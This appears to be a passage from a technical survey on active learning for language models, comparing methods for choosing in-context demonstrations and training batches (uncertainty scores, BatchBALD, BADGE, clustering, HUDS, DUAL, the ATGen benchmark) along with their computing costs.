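A few labelled examples can also go into the prompt as demonstrations, a technique called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so a demonstration can't fill a gap in its knowledge the way training might. It mainly shows the model what kind of input it will get and how to answer, so there is less reason to expect difficult examples to be the most useful.

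*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods of choosing the 16 demonstrations in each prompt, using 15 models of up to 30 billion parameters on 24 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The uncertainty method chose the inputs with the highest perplexity, measured on the input text without its label. It gave the worst results of the four, below random selection. A varied set of demonstrations did better than a random one.

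The best method was to choose the demonstrations most similar to each test question. On the classification tasks, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with similar demonstrations outperformed GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) with random ones. But this method needs different demonstrations for each question, so almost any example in the pool might have to be labelled, and the method saves little annotation unless the labels already exist.

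Smaller versions of GPT-2 did better with low-perplexity demonstrations, while larger models began to benefit from high-perplexity ones. This benefit was clearest for GPT-NeoX, which is small by current standards, so the poor overall result for choosing examples by uncertainty may not hold for newer models.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Power of LLM Uncertainty for Active In-Context Example Selection*, tested disagreement between answers as well as entropy and perplexity. The tasks were recognising sarcastic headlines, humorous texts and the sentiment of financial news. The table gives the average accuracy with one demonstration per class.

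| How the demonstrations were chosen | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.2 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| Highest entropy | 67.1 | 77.5 | – |
| Highest perplexity | 67.2 | 77.9 | – |
| Most similar to the test question | 66.6 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| Disagreement between three sampled answers | 67.6 | 79.5 | 85.4 |
| Disagreement when the prompt suggests an answer | 70.3 | 81.5 | 85.2 |

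Choosing examples by entropy or perplexity did no better than random choice for Llama 2 and worse than random choice for Mistral. Choosing them by disagreement between sampled answers beat random choice for all three models, but by at most 0.4 points.

The last row is the researchers' own method. The model classifies each text once normally, once with the correct label in the prompt and once with a wrong label. A text counts as uncertain if the model is right in some of these cases and wrong in others. This method gave the largest gains for Llama 2 and Mistral, but it requires the correct label for every text in the pool. The researchers also used a labelled validation set to decide which category of texts to take demonstrations from. The method can therefore help someone choose examples from a labelled dataset, but it can't reduce the number of labels needed.

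A more direct way to study selection is to measure how useful each demonstration is and then check which scores predict its usefulness. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) did this for about 1,000 candidates per dataset, using each one as the only demonstration for every test question and recording the accuracy. Some demonstrations made a model less accurate than it was with none.

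They then tried to predict these differences from the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading the prompt. They summarised the activations in several ways, including by their average size, variance and largest value. None of these summaries predicted the differences reliably. Across all tasks and models, the strongest rank correlation with accuracy was about 0.33, and many were close to zero.

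Osman and colleagues recommend other signals, such as model uncertainty, but did not test any uncertainty scores. The entropy and perplexity results in the table above give little reason to expect such scores to work better. Applying the same procedure to mean token probability or lexical similarity would show whether either predicts which demonstrations help.

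## Avoiding redundant and unusual examples when choosing a batch

An uncertainty score rates each input separately, but annotators label inputs in batches. The highest-scoring inputs can make a poor batch even if the model handles all of them badly. They may be so similar that labeling one would improve the model nearly as much as labeling ten. They may also be unlike anything the model will receive in use, so labeling them wouldn't help it with other inputs.

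Suppose a model drafts replies to customers, and there is money for three labels. The table shows invented NSP scores before labelling and after retraining the model on a reply to the first message.

| Message | NSP before labelling | NSP after one label |
|---|---|---|
| How do I reset my password? | 0.62 | (labelled) |
| How can I reset my password? | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| I need to reset my password | 0.60 | 0.17 |
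| Fragment of an error log | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Can I get my invoice in euros? | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Why was my card charged twice? | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The top three messages are all versions of the same password question. Retraining after every label would avoid this redundancy, because the scores of the other two would drop sharply once the model had been trained on one answer. But retraining wouldn't filter out outliers, so the second label would go to the error log, which no customer is likely to send again.

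The amount of redundancy depends on the pool. It was severe in the first batches chosen with NSP from the Enron emails, while the uncertain batches chosen with FLAN-T5 were about as varied as random ones.

### Scoring the batch as a whole

One remedy is to score a set of inputs jointly. BatchBALD extends BALD in this way:

BatchBALD = entropy of all the batch's labels together − average of the same entropy under each dropout mask

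In the earlier example of an unfamiliar drug name, half the masks strongly favour one name and half another, and BALD is 0.637 nats. If the pool contains two copies of the sentence, adding their scores gives 1.27, but BatchBALD for the pair is only 0.68. The second copy adds 0.04 because the first label already shows which masks are right.

BatchBALD's calculation has to consider every combination of labels in the batch, which is difficult for classifiers and infeasible for free text. It doesn't guarantee better training data either. *Towards Efficient Active Learning in NLP via Pretrained Representations* (Vysogorets and Gopal, 2024) compared eight selection methods on five text classification datasets. Plain entropy was among the most consistent, and random selection beat BatchBALD several times.

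BADGE (batch active learning by diverse gradient embeddings) gets uncertainty and variety from one quantity, the gradient, which describes how the weights would change if the model trained on its own prediction. For the output layer of a classifier, the gradient is

(predicted probabilities − 1 for the predicted class) × internal representation of the input

If the model gives its prediction a probability near 1, the first factor is close to zero and the gradient is short. Near-duplicates have similar representations, so their gradients point the same way. BADGE therefore selects examples whose gradients are long and point in different directions. Kessler and colleagues adapted BADGE to language models. They first had to compress the gradients with a random projection because these models have such large output layers.

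### Clustering first, then ranking by uncertainty

A simpler approach is to deal with variety and uncertainty in separate steps. Zhang and colleagues did this in their 2023 work on interactive multi-fidelity learning, which combines expensive labels from people with cheaper, less accurate ones from GPT-3.5. They simulated a budget of 200 human labels and 800 from GPT-3.5, spread over five rounds. Each round had four steps:

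1. Group a random part of the pool into k clusters of similar inputs.
2. Take the input closest to the centre of each cluster.
3. Rank these inputs by mean log-probability and send the least certain to people.
4. Have GPT-3.5 label the rest, with the five most similar human-labelled examples in its prompt.

The number of clusters in round r was

k = 200 / 2^r + 800 / 5

so the first round had 260 clusters, with 100 inputs going to people and 160 to GPT-3.5. The human share then halved each round, which gave GPT-3.5 a good stock of examples early on.

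Near-duplicates usually fall into the same cluster, and the method selects only one of them. An outlier can still be selected if it forms its own cluster. Every selected input gets a label, so uncertainty determines only who labels it, not whether the model trains on it.

The researchers fine-tuned Dolly 2.0, a three-billion-parameter model, on two financial and two medical tasks. With the same mix of labels, their method beat random selection by 4.2 to 7.7 points. They compared it with other methods on two of the tasks, classifying headlines about gold prices (measured by F1) and answering medical exam questions (measured by accuracy).

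| Selection method | Headlines | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 63.8 |
| Smallest margin | 77.3 | 65.3 |
| Clustering only | 76.6 | 66.4 |
| Weighted sum of uncertainty and diversity | 79.2 | 66.9 |
| Clustering, then uncertainty | 81.1 | 68.0 |

Adding uncertainty to clustering improved results by 4.5 points on headlines and 1.5 on the exam. The exam gain is about equal to the standard deviation over three runs, so it may be due to chance.

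Some of the benefit probably comes from more accurate labels. GPT-3.5 labelled 79% of headlines correctly but only 59% of exam questions. Sending the hardest inputs to people avoids some of its mistakes, but this advantage disappears when one annotator supplies every label. Choosing the demonstrations in GPT-3.5's prompt at random instead of by similarity lowered the score by 7.1 points on headlines and 4.4 on the exam, about as much as selecting the training inputs at random did.

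### HUDS

Azeemi, Qazi and Raza (2024), in *To Label or Not to Label*, combined the two aims in a single score for translation, called hybrid uncertainty and diversity sampling (HUDS). It divides the range of uncertainty scores into equal bands, or strata, and averages the BERT embeddings of the sentences in each stratum. The score of a sentence x is

HUDS = λ × distance(x, average of its stratum) + (1 − λ) × uncertainty(x)

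where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings, and uncertainty is the negative mean log-probability. The formula for uncertainty uses the tokens of the unlabelled sentence, although the paper describes it as confidence in the prediction, so it is unclear which text the model scored.

Comparing each sentence with its own stratum lets the method select a sentence the model is fairly certain about if that sentence is unusual for its level of uncertainty. But the score does little to prevent redundancy. Two identical sentences have the same uncertainty and the same distance from the average, so they get the same score and enter the batch together. The distance term also favours outliers, which is the opposite of what IDDS does.

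The researchers started with BART, trained it on 4.5 million general English–German sentence pairs, and then adapted it to medicine, IT and law. They added 1,000 sentences in each of ten rounds, with λ set to 0.5. They also tested on English–French talks. The table gives the final BLEU scores.

| Subject | Random selection | NSP | IDDS | HUDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 32.7 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
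| IT | 29.5 | 30.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Law | 35.2 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 35.6 |
| Talks | 34.8 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 35.5 |

HUDS did best in every case, beating random selection by 0.4 to 1.9 points. NSP alone achieved two fifths to four fifths of that gain. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality that agrees well with human judgement, HUDS barely beat random selection (42.6 compared with 42.5).

Larger batches made more of a difference. When the researchers labelled 5,000 IT sentences per round instead of 1,000, NSP finished slightly below random selection (32.3 compared with 32.5), while HUDS reached 34.0. Redundancy could explain why NSP lost its lead. But if the researchers again scored only 20,000 random sentences from the pool, each batch took a quarter of them, which leaves less room for selection by any score.

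They also varied λ and measured BLEU after a single round.

| Subject | Uncertainty only (λ = 0) | Equal weights (λ = 0.5) | Distance only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 29.6 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Law | 32.8 | 33.0 | 31.2 |
| IT | 28.7 | 29.0 | 28.5 |

Uncertainty contributed more than distance, and mixing them added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Differences between random seeds could easily be that large. Equal weights don't give the two terms equal influence, because the printed formula doesn't put them on a common scale. If uncertainty varies by 3 nats across the pool and distance by 0.3, uncertainty has ten times the effect at λ = 0.5.

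### DUAL

Giouroukis and colleagues designed DUAL (diversity and uncertainty active learning) for summarisation, where both BLEUVar and IDDS had given unreliable results. DUAL uses IDDS to find typical documents unlike those already labelled, and BLEUVar to choose among them:

1. Take the k documents with the highest IDDS scores.
2. Generate several summaries of each with dropout on, and compute BLEUVar.
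3. Discard any document whose BLEUVar is above a cut-off, since it may be noise.
4. Label the remaining document with the highest BLEUVar.
5. Remove the other candidates from the pool, and treat them as labelled when computing IDDS from then on.

The method repeats these steps for part of each batch and fills the rest with random documents. The last of these steps prevents redundancy across rounds. Without it, the researchers found, the method kept returning to the same dense region and picked close neighbours of documents it had already chosen. The random documents help because IDDS sometimes stayed within one cluster of the pool and, since its embeddings never change, had no way to reach the others.

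The table gives the average difference in ROUGE-1 from random selection, over four datasets and three networks.

| Method | After 50 labels | After 150 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BLEUVar | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| IDDS | +0.54 | −0.06 |
| DUAL | +0.89 | +0.30 |

After 150 labels, DUAL beat random selection in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but often by less than 0.1 points. A gain of 1.7 points with PEGASUS on the emails accounts for almost half of the total gain. With FLAN-T5, the strongest model on three of the four datasets, the average gain was 0.04 points. DUAL is therefore most useful for the first few dozen labels, and for models with more to learn about the task.

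It is unclear how much BLEUVar contributes, because DUAL also differs from IDDS in excluding neighbours and adding random documents, and the published comparisons change all three at once. A version that chose randomly among the k candidates would isolate the effect of uncertainty.

### The ATGen benchmark

Each of these methods comes from a paper that promotes it, but Tsvigun and colleagues compared several under the same conditions in ATGen, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small current language model. The tasks were general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), reading comprehension (RACE) and writing subject lines for Enron emails (AESLC). Each round added 1% of the training set for TriviaQA and GSM8K, and ten texts for RACE and AESLC.

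Three methods beat random selection on every task:

- HUDS.
- HADAS, which favours texts on which the model seems likely to hallucinate. It checks whether the output follows from the source, holds together and keeps to the source's content.
- Facility location, the coverage method that also gave Bhatt and colleagues their best results.

On TriviaQA, random selection needed labels for over 12% of the data to match what the best methods achieved with 4%. This is a much larger reduction in labeling than in most earlier text generation experiments.

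ATGen also includes NSP and mean token entropy, but its written results don't list either among the methods that beat random selection. Of the three methods that did, only HUDS uses token probabilities. Facility location doesn't use the model's uncertainty at all, so variety alone was enough to beat random selection in this benchmark.

The researchers repeated the TriviaQA and GSM8K experiments with labels written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On TriviaQA, the threefold saving remained. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by several percentage points for every method, including random selection. HUDS, HADAS and facility location still beat random selection, but IDDS no longer did.

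Tsvigun and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes by DeepSeek-R1 that accumulate over the rounds. A difference in how it writes out solutions could also have contributed, because the small model learns to imitate the format as well as the mathematics. If mistakes are the cause, uncertainty sampling is riskier with model-written labels, since problems that are hard for the small model may also be hard for the large one, and the batch would then contain more wrong labels than a random one. One way to avoid this is to have people label the least certain inputs, as Zhang and colleagues did.

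### ALTO, a corpus from 2026

*ALTO* combines these ideas in a project with real annotators, which aimed to train classifiers to detect online violence against women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Members of the public forwarded examples through messaging apps, and keyword searches on X supplied more. The pools held between 4,798 and 8,710 texts per language, and women from the regions labelled about 1,000 texts per language.

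| Batch | Texts per language | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50–100 | Clustering, for variety |
| Second | 100–137 | Nearest and farthest neighbours of labelled texts |
| Third | 113–194 or 217 | Entropy and activations of a two-class model |
| Later | 557–742 | Entropy and activations of a model with more labels |

The entropy score divides by its largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1 however many classes there are:

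normalised entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

The researchers took the most uncertain texts separately for each predicted label, which stops one label from filling the batch. They identified unusual texts by the size of the activations in the network's last layer. Unlike in summarisation, they wanted unusual texts, because the corpus was meant to include rare kinds of abuse.

After each of the first two batches, the researchers discussed disagreements with the annotators and rewrote unclear instructions, for example on how to label female slurs aimed at men. Simulations don't capture this benefit of working in rounds. Labelling fewer examples also exposed the annotators to less distressing material.

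Fine-tuning on the corpus and existing datasets raised F1 over the best existing model, from 0.73 to 0.82 in Arabic, from 0.68 to 0.74 in French and from 0.52 to 0.68 in Swahili. There was no comparison with randomly chosen texts, so the selection method may not have caused any of the improvement. The test texts came from the same selected corpus, in which 43% of texts were abusive. On other datasets, in which 7% were abusive, the best F1 was 0.63 in Arabic and 0.43 in French. A project that uses active learning needs a separate random sample to estimate how its model will perform in practice.

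### What selection costs in computing time

Scoring by a single output requires one generated text for every input in the pool, in every round. Scores that compare several outputs multiply this:

outputs to generate = pool size × samples per input × rounds

With 10,000 inputs, ten samples per input and five rounds, the model has to generate 500,000 texts to choose perhaps 1,000 inputs for labelling. At 20 texts per second this takes about seven hours, compared with 42 minutes for a score that needs only one output per input. Retraining the model each round takes additional time.

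Giouroukis and colleagues timed both parts on a single graphics card. The table shows the average seconds per round, with ten labels added each round.

| Network and texts | Selection by BLEUVar | Selection by DUAL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, emails | 25 | 21 | 74 |
| PEGASUS, US bills | 149 | 110 | 125 |
| FLAN-T5, Reddit posts | 178 | 111 | 40 |

For FLAN-T5 on Reddit posts, selecting examples with BLEUVar took more than four times as long as training. DUAL was faster because it generates summaries only for its candidates, although these times exclude first computing the embeddings.

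With classifiers, retraining usually takes the larger share of the compute. Vysogorets and Gopal fine-tuned BERT to decide whether a sentence answers a question, starting from scratch in each of 39 rounds and adding 50 labels at a time. They compared this with a shortcut in which BERT converts every text to a fixed list of numbers once, and logistic regression, a simple classifier, learns from those numbers during the rounds. BERT is then fine-tuned only at the end.

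| Step | BERT retrained every round | Simple classifier until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the texts | – | 261 s |
| Retraining, all rounds | 79,000 s | 5 s |
| Scoring the pool, all rounds | 12,000 s | 356 s |
| Final fine-tuning | 7,000 s | 7,000 s |
| Final accuracy | 79.6% | 79.1% |

The shortcut reduced the total from 27 hours to about two, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also spared the annotators an average wait of 39 minutes between batches. Labels chosen with BERT worked for training RoBERTa as well, so a project can change models later without starting again.

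### Ways to reduce the cost

Logistic regression can't generate text, so the nearest equivalent is to score the pool with a smaller language model. This works only if the same inputs are difficult for both models, which was often not the case in the active testing experiments. The reduction in computation may also be modest. Vysogorets and Gopal point out that DistilBERT, which others have used to choose data for BERT, has only 40% fewer parameters than BERT.

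Scoring a random part of the pool is more common. Azeemi and colleagues scored 20,000 sentences from pools of 220,000 to 470,000, which cut the amount of scoring by a factor of at least 11. A random part also contains fewer near-duplicates and extreme outliers, so scoring only that part can improve the batch.

Choosing all the examples in a single round avoids repeated retraining, and ATGen recommends it when people do the labelling. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each round of fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter model took 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics cards, so five rounds took about an hour. Using one round instead lowered the results by 4.2 to 5.6 points across the four tasks. This removed most of the advantage over random selection, leaving 0 to 2.9 points.

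Whether active learning is worth the computing cost depends mainly on the price of a label. Tsvigun and colleagues estimate that it can cut the cost of model-written labels by a factor of two to four, but they treat retraining on the user's own hardware as free. If a graphics card costs two dollars an hour, the 27 hours in the BERT experiment cost 54 dollars. Avoiding 500 specialised translations at five dollars each would save 2,500 dollars. If a model writes the labels for one cent each, the saving is only five dollars, and labelling more random examples would be cheaper.
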